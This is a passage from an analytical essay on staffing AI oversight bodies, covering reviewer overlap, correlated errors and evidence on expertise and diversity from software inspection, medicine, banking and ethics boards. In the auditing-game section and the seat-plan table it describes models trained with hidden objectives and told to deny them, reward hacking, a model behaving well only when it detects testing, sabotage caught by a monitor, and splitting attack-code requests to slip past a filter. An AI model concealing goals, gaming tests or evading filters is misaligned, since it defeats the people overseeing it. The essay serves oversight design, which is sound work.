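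Basili's group simulated teams partly because they had too few developers to form real ones, and partly because earlier experiments had suggested that meetings add little. In those experiments, the defects that groups lost in meetings outweighed the new ones they found. When a group drops a defect that one reviewer has written down, that is a failure of pass-through, which simulated teams cannot reveal.

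### Choosing reviewers who think differently

Goswami, Walia and Singh (2015) came closer to the appointing committee's question in *Using Learning Styles of Software Professionals to Improve their Inspection Team Performance*, because they varied who was on the team. Nineteen software professionals filled in a 44-question survey about how they prefer to take in information, such as in pictures or words. Each then spent an hour alone looking for 30 planted faults in a ten-page document.

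The researchers built virtual teams of two to ten people and sorted them by how much the members' learning styles differed. Among teams of five, those with the most similar styles found 13.42 faults on average, and those with the most different styles found 17.45.

Four extra faults out of 30 would be well worth having. But in teams of five, dissimilarity accounted for only about 7% of the variation in results, so a committee that chose members by learning style alone would often pick the wrong team. The evidence is also thinner than the number of teams suggests, because all 11,628 possible teams of five reuse the same nineteen people's lists. One unusually good reviewer with an uncommon learning style could raise the average of thousands of "dissimilar" teams. The style group with the best results also had a lot of experience in analysing requirements, which may be why it did well.

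A direct record of what reviewers miss is better than a questionnaire about how they think. Learning style is at best a clue to whether reviewers miss the same problems, and a committee that has tested its reviewers can count those shared misses directly.

### What adding more people can do

Work on usability, which is about how easily people can use a piece of software, has produced a simple formula for the effect of numbers. Nielsen and Landauer fitted it to eleven studies:

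Found(*i*) = *N* × [1 − (1 − λ)^*i*]

*N* is the total number of problems, *i* is the number of reviewers or test users, and λ is the chance that one of them finds an average problem. Each new person finds the same share of the remaining problems. The average λ in these studies was 0.31, so one person finds 31% of the problems, three find 67% and five find 84%.

Many oversight bodies have about five members, but the share of problems five people would find depends on the system, since λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest value was for an office package made up of several programs, where five people would find only 47% of the problems. Fifteen test users found 145 problems in it, and 76 of those came up with only one user each. A large AI model with many uses is probably closer to the office package than to a simple telephone menu.

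The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable and their discoveries as unrelated, so it can't help a committee choose between F and G. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, however, Nielsen (1992) found that usability specialists did better than non-specialists, and "double experts", who also knew the kind of system under review, did better still.

### Pooled diagnoses and the need for similar accuracy

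Medicine has the largest collections of independent judgements on the same cases, and they mostly support using several people. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* pooled doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for 1,333 cases, giving more weight to the diagnoses that each doctor ranked higher. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, single diagnosticians were right 46% of the time, compared with 76% for pooled groups of ten. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) found a benefit from groups as small as two, and found that groups of nonspecialists outperformed individual specialists.

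A group of doctors can more easily outperform its average member than its best one. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. Groups did better than their best member only when the members had similar accuracy, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* reports the same pattern for X-rays of the spine.

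If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated errors, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If instead one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, which is worse than relying on the best doctor alone.

This doesn't rule out appointing someone like G, who caught only nine of the 20 problems. The Kurvers study combined the doctors' judgements into a single diagnosis, either by majority or by taking the most confident doctor's view, and under those rules a weak member can displace a good judgement. When a body investigates any concern that one member raises, G's misses don't stop her colleagues from catching those problems. The body would still have to investigate her false alarms, which is another reason to include clean cases in the test.

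The 2019 study by Kurvers and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the case for complementary groups. It found that people whose decisions resemble those of others tend to be the most accurate. Suppose a colleague is right 80% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with him on 74% of cases (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%), while someone who is right 60% of the time will agree with him on only 56%. Good judges keep reaching the right answer, so they agree more often than poor judges, who go wrong in many different ways.

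People whose decisions were more similar to others' were also more accurate. The correlation was 0.56 for breast cancer and about 0.84 for skin cancer, political forecasts and a quiz about city sizes. Under majority vote, groups of three whose members decided alike also did better than groups whose members differed. So some candidates disagree with everyone because they are bad at the task.

However, the pattern held only for cases that most people got right. On what Kurvers and colleagues call "wicked" cases, where the majority was wrong, people who agreed with the others were no more accurate. An oversight body exists largely for such cases. An appointing committee that selected for agreement alone would tend to screen out the one person who could see what the others missed. It would do better to use ordinary cases to reject candidates with poor judgement, and then compare the rest on problems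 that most people miss.

### Programmers who worked apart and failed together

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote among the outputs. If each program failed once in a thousand uses, and the failures were unrelated, a given pair would fail together only once in a million.

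Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals showed an incoming missile, and told them not to discuss it with one another. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If failures were unrelated, the individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

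The students had made the same mistakes. Several checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, but forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Mixing students from the two universities would not have helped, because in the preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same place.

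Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that the idea has come back now that AI can write many versions of a program cheaply.

A different employer or university on a CV is therefore only weak evidence to an appointing committee of a different blind spot. The test table is better evidence, especially the columns for hard problems. But most of these programmers were students with broadly similar training in computing and mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a biologist or a fraud investigator would have failed in the same places.

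### Auditing games with AI models

AI researchers have a version of the planted-problem test called an *auditing game*. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran one in which four teams had different kinds of access to the model. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

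Four teams are too few to rank kinds of reviewer, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit to it. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It did this 16 times per model with each set of tools.

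The results can be read as a table of reviewers against problems. In the default set-up, the agent could only chat with the model, while in another it could also read transcripts from Petri, a program that puts a model through many staged conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The last two columns below are calculated assuming that separate attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Hidden behaviour | Default agent | Agent with Petri | Two default attempts | One attempt of each kind |
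|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 | 46% | 74% |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 | 99.6% | 97% |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% | | |

If reviewers were chosen by individual score, both would be default agents, since the default agent has the better overall rate. But on these two behaviours, a mixed pair would find 85% on average, compared with 73% for a pair of default agents. Sheshadri and colleagues picked out these behaviours because the contrast was clear, so the mixed pair's advantage across all 14 behaviours is probably smaller and could disappear.

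One reviewer with both sources of information did worse than two reviewers. The agent with Petri could still chat with the model as before, but when it read the summaries it asked about a third as many questions of its own, and those often pursued ideas from Petri. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and fairly small model, and a person might handle the extra reading better, though a long briefing before a meeting can narrow people's questions too.

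Success also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time on models with the easiest kind of training and 22% on those with the hardest. The best tools helped a lot on some of the easier models, but on the hardest, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. A committee that plants only one kind of flaw may pick reviewers who are good at finding that kind but few others.

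### Estimating what everyone missed

In an oversight body's actual work, the problems aren't planted, so nobody knows how many there are. The overlap between the problems that two reviewers find separately gives a rough estimate of the total.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems in a release file and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If she finds half of everything, her 10 problems are half of the total, so the total is 20. In general:

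estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

One reviewer found 12 problems and the other found 10, including 6 that both found, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems, so they probably missed 4. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Nielsen and Landauer's formula, applied to two reviewers, also gives about 20.

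The estimate is unreliable when the numbers are small. An overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 7 missed problems, and an overlap of 7 would give 2. Nielsen and Landauer found that estimates from four reviewers typically varied by about 21% of the total number of problems, and estimates from ten reviewers by about 5%.

Correlated errors make the estimate too low. Suppose the file contains ten more problems that neither reviewer could notice, because both were trained to look elsewhere. The calculation still gives 20, although the true total is 30. The same happens in less extreme cases, where some problems are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. Both reviewers find mostly the easy ones, and their large overlap makes it seem that little is left to find.

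Reviewers chosen to complement one another have the opposite effect, making the estimate too high. Suppose a file has ten cybersecurity problems and ten biological ones. A security specialist finds nine cybersecurity problems and three biological ones, while a biologist finds one cybersecurity problem and nine biological ones. If four of the problems they found are the same, the estimate is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. Together they found 18 problems, so the estimate implies that they missed 12, but they missed only 2. If they had found none of the same problems, the formula would require dividing by zero.

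So this method becomes a less reliable measure of a group's performance as the committee gets better at choosing members who complement each other. To get around this, the committee can sometimes ask a second security specialist to review the same file separately, then compare only the security problems the two specialists found. Two people from one field probably share some blind spots, so the result is best read as a minimum.

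### A fair trial of the two methods

None of the inspection or diagnostic studies compared decisions made together by the highest individual scorers with those made by a group of the same size whose members catch what the others miss. In a fair trial, applicants in many separate pools would take a planted-problem test. For each pool, the organisers would toss a coin to decide whether to appoint the highest scorers or the group whose members together caught the most problems. Each group would then meet, read a new file containing one serious planted danger, and write a decision. Graders who don't know how the organisers chose the group would check whether the decision deals with the danger.

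Suppose groups chosen by individual scoring succeed 50% of the time, and the organisers want to be able to detect an improvement to 70%. By convention they accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and they want an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a real one. The number of groups needed for each method is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

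The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The 180 groups of five need 900 people, not counting rejected applicants. To detect a smaller improvement, from 50% to 60%, the trial would need almost 390 groups per method. A trial with only ten groups per method would therefore provide very little evidence about which method is better.

Organisers can need fewer people if they give each group several files. A group's results on different files tend to be alike, so one group with four files provides less information than four groups with one file each. If the correlation between a group's results on different files were 0.2, one group with four files would provide as much information as 2.5 groups with one file each, and about 36 groups per method would be enough.

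Every member's private notes should also be collected before the discussion starts. Comparing the notes with the group's decision shows whether anyone noticed the danger and whether the group acted on it. If groups with complementary members notice more dangers but make no better decisions, the selection of members worked but its benefit was lost during the discussion.

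## Settling the mix of expertise

Few appointing committees will have test results for everyone they might invite, so they usually start with a mix of professions, such as two machine-learning researchers, a lawyer and someone from security. A person's profession is only a rough guide to what they would notice, but lawmakers have relied on it for decades when setting up review bodies.

### Rules for the whole body

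In the US, federally funded studies on human subjects need approval from an institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee. The Code of Federal Regulations' section *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members "with varying backgrounds". HHS, the federal health department, requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are not. The Office of Research Integrity's *Human Subjects Brief History* adds that each board must have at least one member with no affiliation to the institution.

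These minimums are low. One person can count as both the nonscientist and the unaffiliated member, and sometimes does, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*. A committee of four heart surgeons and a retired schoolteacher would meet all three. Britain's National Health Service asks for more. Its committees have up to 18 members, and a third of them are lay, meaning roughly that they neither work mainly in research nor belong to a registered healthcare profession, as *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* explains. A full committee therefore has six lay members, so none has to serve alone.

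For AI, the most detailed rules are those for the European Union's scientific panel. The panel advises the AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Its numerical quotas are about nationality:

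- Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets at least one expert and at most three, if suitable people apply.
- At least four-fifths of the experts must come from those 30 countries, which is 48 on a full panel.

The experts must be "multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary", but no field has a quota. The Commission can waive the one-to-three rule if following it would leave important areas of expertise uncovered. Between equally qualified candidates, the Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, must also balance fields, regions and sexes.

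The EU panel's members took up their appointments on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the European Commission recruited the full 60. Sixty people can cover a great many specialities, but for each task the Commission may appoint just one lead author and two contributors. The other 57 can still contribute, because members can also start work on an alert themselves. But if three people do most of the reading on a given model, their combined expertise matters more than that of the whole panel.

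German banking law comes closer to a true coverage rule. Since 2009, the members of a bank's supervisory board "as a whole" must have the knowledge, skills and experience to do their job. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, compared boards in 2008 and 2023 and found that the law had made little difference. Competence had risen slightly at most banks, and the publicly owned ones still lagged. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010. It vets candidates individually, which makes a rule about the whole board awkward to enforce, since it can hardly reject an otherwise acceptable candidate for being too similar to the other members.

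Hau and colleagues' own measure has the same weakness. They gave each director one point for each of 14 criteria they met on education, financial experience and management experience, then averaged the directors' scores. Suppose every member of one board meets the same seven criteria, while on another board half the members meet those seven and the other half meet the remaining seven. Both boards score 7, though nobody on the first meets the other seven criteria.

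### Whether more experts of one kind help

Banks provide the best evidence on how many experts of the same kind a board should have, because there are thousands of banks and their failures are easy to identify.

In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik followed 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012 to study how the share of bankers on a board affects a bank's chance of survival. They found no clear relationship in the whole sample. But among banks in uncertain conditions, those with a higher share of bankers on the board were more likely to fail. The two researchers explain in *Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) that uncertain conditions meant growing fast, lending in unusual markets or facing fierce local competition.

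They also interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants to find out why. Some described bankers who brought habits from earlier jobs and couldn't look at a situation afresh. Others described overconfidence. One banker boasted that "Every deal is doable; you just have to know how to structure it", according to IESE Business School's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016). Because people expect an expert to know the answer, she may be tempted to hide gaps in her knowledge. Other directors were also reluctant to challenge people with long careers in banking. The chief executive of a bank with few bankers on its board said that when its directors see something they dislike, "no one is afraid to bring it up".

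This is evidence against filling a board with bankers, but it doesn't support excluding them, because most boards in the sample had at least two bankers among about ten directors. The interviews make the explanation plausible but don't prove it, since a bank that planned to take big risks might have recruited more bankers for that purpose. Even so, the banks facing uncertainty are the most similar to an AI developer, which grows fast and sells a product that nobody fully understands.

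Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied American banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. They counted how many independent directors, meaning those from outside the company's management, had financial expertise. Their broad definition included bankers, accountants, finance professors and hedge fund managers. On average, 22% of independent directors qualified in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had no such director.

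Bank shares in the sample lost an average of 40% during 2007 and 2008. Where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between two banks), the shares lost a further 5%. Once Minton and colleagues allowed for how much each bank had lent on real estate and how it funded itself, this link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks.

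Those directors may have understood the risks. Banks with more financial experts on their boards had done better in 2006, and the large ones among them had held less capital. Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that were good for shareholders, who keep the gains in good years while the government absorbs part of the losses in a disaster. The final version of the paper, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), also rules out the explanation that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve the executives' plans.

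If that is right, the experts failed at the fourth step, the decision, and adding more people who could notice the danger would have achieved little. An AI oversight body could fail in the same way if its most knowledgeable members thought their job was to protect the company's lead. OpenAI's agreement with California includes a ban on weighing shareholders' interests, which guards against this.

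#### The case for more expertise

Evidence from Germany suggests the opposite. Hau and Thum's original study of 29 banks with assets of more than €40 billion found that those with more competent boards lost less in the 2007–08 crisis. Several publicly owned banks whose boards knew little about complex financial products did disastrously.

Hau and colleagues also discuss Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that ran into a liquidity crisis in March 2023. They quote the journalist Dirk Schütz on two people appointed to its board in 2015. One was the head of the drug company Roche, and the other was Sebastian Thrun, whom Schütz calls a luminary for self-driving cars "but hardly for ailing balance sheets". Both were brilliant in their fields and would have scored well on a general test of ability.

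Most of the later studies that Hau and colleagues list linked competent boards to better results, although the list includes neither Minton's paper nor Almandoz and Tilcsik's. The German banks and the community banks fit the explanation that the first few experts help and the rest do harm, but Minton's banks fit it badly, because financial experts were a minority on most of those boards too. The studies also define expertise differently and measure different things (losses, share prices, survival), and all of their findings are correlations. Minton and colleagues warn that banks with an appetite for risk may have appointed more financiers.

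An AI oversight body needs some members with the skills to build the model it oversees, but the bank studies give no reason to fill every seat with such people.

#### Experts judging their own field

Another reason to worry about specialists is that they have favourites. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined this at the US National Institutes of Health, where panels of scientists judge applications for research money. A reviewer who works in the same area as the applicant knows more about the proposal, but may also want that area to be funded.

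The effects of a reviewer's knowledge and bias look alike if one only counts how many applications succeed. Li (2013) set out a way to separate them in an earlier draft. A knowledgeable reviewer should help strong applications and hurt weak ones, because she can tell them apart, while a biased reviewer helps both. As an invented example, suppose strong applications normally succeed 40% of the time and weak ones 10%. Knowledge alone might change these rates to 50% and 5%, while bias alone might change them to 45% and 15%.

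Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge at least made up for the bias. A funder that insisted on impartial reviewers could therefore end up supporting worse science.

The same problem will come up on AI bodies. The person best placed to judge whether a monitoring technique works may be the person who invented it. Li's result is a reason to appoint the inventor anyway, alongside someone who has no attachment to the technique. Financial interest is a separate matter, since a reviewer can favor a method without owning shares in it. Grant panels also differ from oversight bodies in that they compare many proposals and can be slightly wrong about most of them without much harm, whereas a single bad release may do great harm.

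### What lay members notice

Ethics boards have included people without scientific training for decades, so their records should show what such people add. In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) taped 17 meetings at large American medical research centres and coded what everyone said. They also interviewed 15 community members (those with no other tie to the institution) and 152 other members and staff.

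These boards assign reviewers to each application, and the primary reviewer has the main responsibility for it. Community members were seldom primary reviewers and were hesitant to take the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than others in those roles, but they were more likely than their colleagues to concentrate on confidentiality when they reviewed an application. When they had no assigned role, they played a markedly greater part in the discussion and talked more about what the consent form told patients.

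The community members noticed different things. Someone who reads a consent form as a patient would can spot a confusing paragraph that a cardiologist no longer notices. Lidz and colleagues thought these members offered a nonscientific view more than they represented any community. But the study measured what members said, so it is harder to know whether their comments made anyone's treatment safer.

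In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) also found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board effective. They searched for every empirical study on the subject in English and found 38, 16 of them from the US. Nineteen of the studies were surveys and 13 relied on interviews, so most of what researchers know comes from what members and staff say about their own boards.

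A single lay member seems unlikely to be an effective check on the scientists. Lay members mostly concentrate on the consent form and rely heavily on the scientists for the rest of the application. In several studies, scientists and physicians dominated the discussion. Lay members' experiences vary, though. *Aligning clinical research ethics* reports that the 28 nonscientists on the 14 boards at the National Institutes of Health said they contributed actively and felt heard, while those at academic health centres said they felt ill prepared and not respected.

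In the review by Tumilty and colleagues, nonscientists on ethics boards tended to see themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards, who may have had no more scientific training, saw themselves as experts on their own community. The job description seems to explain the difference. "Nonscientist" describes a person only by what she isn't, so an AI company that appoints a fraud investigator would probably do better to call her that than its "public member".

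### When the others defer

A serious argument against mixed bodies is that members without technical training can't follow the evidence. Suppose a company reports in a release file that a model attempted sabotage in 2 of 4,000 test runs, and considers this acceptable because a monitor caught both attempts. A member who has never worked with such monitors can't tell whether it would catch a third. She can accept the specialists' word, in which case she adds nothing on that point, or she can object on a guess, and a body that investigates many of her guesses will soon stop listening to her.

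Adding one member who understands AI can weaken an oversight body's scrutiny. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, warn company boards of this in *Board Oversight of AI*, published in April by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They argue that once a board has a designated AI expert, the other directors may defer to her too much and challenge management less, and that over time they have less reason to learn about AI themselves.

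They offer no data for this, and they don't oppose such appointments if a company can find a good candidate. The community bank interviews describe the same deference, though on boards with many experts. A lone expert might well inspire even more deference, since nobody else in the room could contradict her.

Most of their readers sit on the boards of companies for which AI is a sideline. An AI developer's whole business is AI, so a safety committee there would make no sense without an AI expert. It is sensible to appoint at least two, preferably from different schools of thought. When two experts disagree about the monitor, the other members learn that the question is open, which they could not have learned from one expert. Experiments by Woolley and colleagues suggest that experts also need to work out with the rest of the group how their knowledge will be used.

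Gesser and colleagues would also like every director to have basic AI literacy. An oversight body might reasonably expect each member to be able to read a test report and explain in her own words what the company measured and what would count as a bad result. Members would need some training to do this, but not a computer science degree.

The lawyers also mention the option of doing without expert directors and relying on management and outside advisers. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts. Relying on them may be fine for a supermarket chain that buys an AI system to forecast demand. But an oversight body that relied on the developer's management would be getting its information from the people it exists to check. Independent advisers are a better choice, and ethics boards that consulted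 outside experts found them helpful, according to Tumilty and colleagues. However, somebody on the board first has to realise that a question needs an outside expert, and boards with the largest gaps in expertise are the least likely to do so.

### Three kinds of diversity

People who call for a "diverse" oversight body may mean demographic diversity (sex, age, ethnicity and the like), occupational diversity (training and work), or cognitive diversity (what people know and how they approach a problem). Only cognitive diversity directly affects coverage, but appointing committees often use the other two as stand-ins because they are easier to see.

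Indexes of occupational diversity can mislead. Almandoz and Tilcsik compare a board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians with a board of two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians. Any standard index would rate the two boards as equally diverse, because each has groups of five, three and two. But what mattered in their study was the share of bankers, which is 50% on the first board and 20% on the second.

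#### Women directors and product recalls

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examines demographic diversity on the boards of companies that make drugs and medical devices. The study covers 4,271 recalls by 92 American companies between 2002 and 2013. It compares each company with itself as women joined or left its board, so lasting differences between companies could not explain the results.

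Women held 14% of the board seats on average. When their share rose by one standard deviation, companies recalled products with the most dangerous defects 16 days sooner and made 30% more recalls for minor defects, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary. Roddel's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than boards with none, a 35% reduction.

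One woman was enough to increase the number of minor recalls, which a company can often avoid making. It took at least two to increase the number of serious recalls, which cost a company far more. This fits the idea that a member who is alone with a concern has a lower pass-through probability than one who has support.

The study provides little evidence about noticing problems, however. Wowak and colleagues counted from when the company first learned of the defect, so the 16 days reflect only how people handled a problem that had already been found. The study also can't separate the effect of sex from that of occupation, because the women may have had different careers from the men they sat with, and the researchers did not adjust for directors' professional backgrounds. An AI company could take the study as evidence that who sits on a board affects how fast the board acts on bad news, but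 concluding that women are better at spotting flaws in a model would be a stretch.

#### What a small average can hide

Researchers have run many studies of diversity and team performance, and a single striking result can easily be a fluke. Wallrich and colleagues (2024) pooled this research in a registered meta-analysis, committing to their methods before they knew the results. The average relationship with team performance was very small for each of the three kinds of diversity.

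Like the later versions of Hong and Page's simulation, this is evidence against choosing people merely because they are different.

An average over ordinary work is much weaker evidence about rare problems than about routine ones, because rare problems barely affect it. Suppose that half of all review bodies are mixed and half are uniform, and that both kinds get 90% of routine decisions right. One decision in a hundred involves an unusual danger, which uniform bodies catch 30% of the time and mixed bodies 60%. Catching these dangers matters most, and mixed bodies do it twice as often. Yet their success rate over all decisions is 89.7%, against 89.4% for uniform bodies, and the correlation between being mixed and being right is about 0.005. Researchers would need more than 300,000 decisions to have a good chance of detecting it.

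By the same arithmetic, the average would look equally flat if mixed bodies were half as good at catching rare dangers. So nobody can infer from a tiny average whether a mixed AI body would catch more. The average also combines teams whose differences were relevant to their task with teams whose differences weren't. An oversight body can at least avoid irrelevant differences by starting from the problems it needs to catch.

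### A seat plan for an AI oversight body

Suppose an AI company is setting up a five-person body to review its releases. Before considering candidates, it can list the types of problem that might appear in a release file and write down who would probably notice each one without help. The marks below are informed guesses.

| Type of problem | What it might look like in the file | Who would probably notice |
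|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | The model behaves well mainly in the runs where it has recognised that it is being tested | Alignment researcher |
| Misuse: cyberattacks | The filter blocks a request for attack code, but passes the same request in several innocent-looking parts | Security engineer |
| Misuse: dangerous pathogens | The tests ask for textbook facts, while the real obstacle for an amateur is practical laboratory advice | Virologist |
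| Misuse: fraud | No test covers long conversations in which the model gradually wins a victim's trust | Fraud investigator |
| Security | Dozens of contractors can copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Security engineer |
| Evaluation validity | The company chose the pass mark after it had seen the results | Alignment researcher, trial statistician |
| Organisational pressure | A warning in the first draft of the risk assessment is missing from the final one, and the launch date hasn't moved | Fraud investigator, accident investigator |

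In this table, an alignment researcher studies how to make models do what their developers intend. A trial statistician designs and checks medical trials, where choosing the pass mark after seeing the results is a notorious way to cheat.

Suppose the company first plans to appoint the four most distinguished alignment researchers it can find, plus a security engineer. Together they would cover four of the seven rows, but nobody would notice the problems with pathogens, fraud or organisational pressure.

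The company can keep one researcher and the engineer, then add the people who fill the most remaining gaps. A fraud investigator covers two more rows, because people who have spent years reading falsified accounts tend to ask what happened to the earlier draft. A virologist covers the last row, so these four people cover all seven and leave one seat open.

The fifth seat can go to someone whose expertise overlaps with a colleague's. A second alignment researcher would provide a second expert for two rows of the table, both highly technical, while the statistician would do so for only one. So the researcher looks like the better choice, ideally one who distrusts the first researcher's methods. If both researchers trained in the same laboratory and would check a test in the same way, the statistician would probably add more than the table suggests.

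It remains to ask whether this mixed body would still come out ahead if its lone specialists had trouble getting a hearing. Suppose that the file contains one problem of each type, and that a member who shares a concern with at least one colleague has a 50% chance of getting it through to the decision. Two such members then succeed 75% of the time and four succeed 94% of the time. Let *x* be the chance for a member who is alone with a concern. The expected number of problems that each body acts on is:

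- **Four researchers and an engineer:** 2 × 0.94 + 2*x*
- **The mixed body:** 2 × 0.75 + 5*x*

If *x* is 0.25, half the chance of a member with support, the mixed body acts on 2.75 problems and the body of four researchers on about 2.4. The two bodies act on the same number when *x* is about one in eight. Below that, the virologist and the fraud investigator are ignored so often that the company would do at least as well with its four researchers.

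The weakest part of such a plan is usually the list of rows. If the company had written "misuse" as a single row, the security engineer would have earned a tick for it, the table would have looked nearly complete, and nobody would have looked for a virologist. The remaining rows may have similar gaps. "Security" covers both criminals and spies, and an engineer who is good at keeping out criminals may have little idea how a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. Whoever draws up the table should therefore show it to people from each field and ask them to split any row they think contains two different problems. They should also check the ticks, ideally with a planted-problem test, because the virologist they choose may miss problems that a virologist is expected to notice.

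If the rows are split finely enough, five people won't be able to cover them all. The company can then keep a list of outside specialists, much as the EU keeps a reserve list of qualified experts who did not get a seat on its panel. It should decide in advance when to consult them. For example, if every file on a model that can give chemistry advice goes automatically to a chemist, the body doesn't have to depend on a virologist and a fraud investigator to realise they need one.

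## Insiders, outsiders and access to information

A seat plan lists the kinds of knowledge a body needs, but not whether each member should come from inside the company. A security engineer from inside the company, for example, would already know that the monitoring system crashes every few weeks and that nobody has fixed it. But opposing a release may put her salary, her shares and her relationship with her manager at risk. An engineer from a university risks little by objecting, but she may never hear about the crashes.

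Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe the same trade-off for whole boards. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works in practice, but management can disband the board, and its members have little protection if they push for something management doesn't want. An external board is freer to criticise and can bind the company through a contract, but it depends on public information and what the company chooses to share.

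So insiders should be better at noticing problems and outsiders better at speaking up. The claim about outsiders is easier to check because some committees publish their votes.

### Who objects

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, consists of five senior Bank officials and four outside experts, whom the finance minister appoints for three-year terms. All nine vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted.

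| Votes at the 16 meetings of 2022 and 2023 | Cast | Against the decision | Dissent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal members | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| External members | 64 | 38 | 59% |

The gap is huge, but the voting rule exaggerates it, because five officials who agree are already a majority of nine and can't be outvoted. These were also unusual years, in which inflation passed 11% and the committee raised interest rates from 0.25% to 5.25%.

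The external members dissented in favour of both higher and lower interest rates. In December 2022 Catherine Mann wanted a bigger increase than the majority did, while Swati Dhingra and Silvana Tenreyro wanted none. At least one side was wrong, so a high dissent rate doesn't prove good judgement, but it does suggest that outsiders on this committee feel free to say what they think.

Outside members may take time to start voting differently from insiders. *Delayed Doves* (Hansen and McMahon, 2008) found that external members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee voted much like internal members at first and began to favour lower interest rates after about a year. An oversight body whose outside members have just arrived may therefore look more united than it will later.

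#### Company boards

Company directors object far less often. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyzes the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed. Management presented a single option on 99% of the issues.

The directors still took an active part. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive. Anyone judging an AI oversight body should probably count its requests for information as well as its votes against management, since requests are more common and come earlier. It would also help if the company had to present at least two options, such as releasing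 now and releasing after another month of tests.

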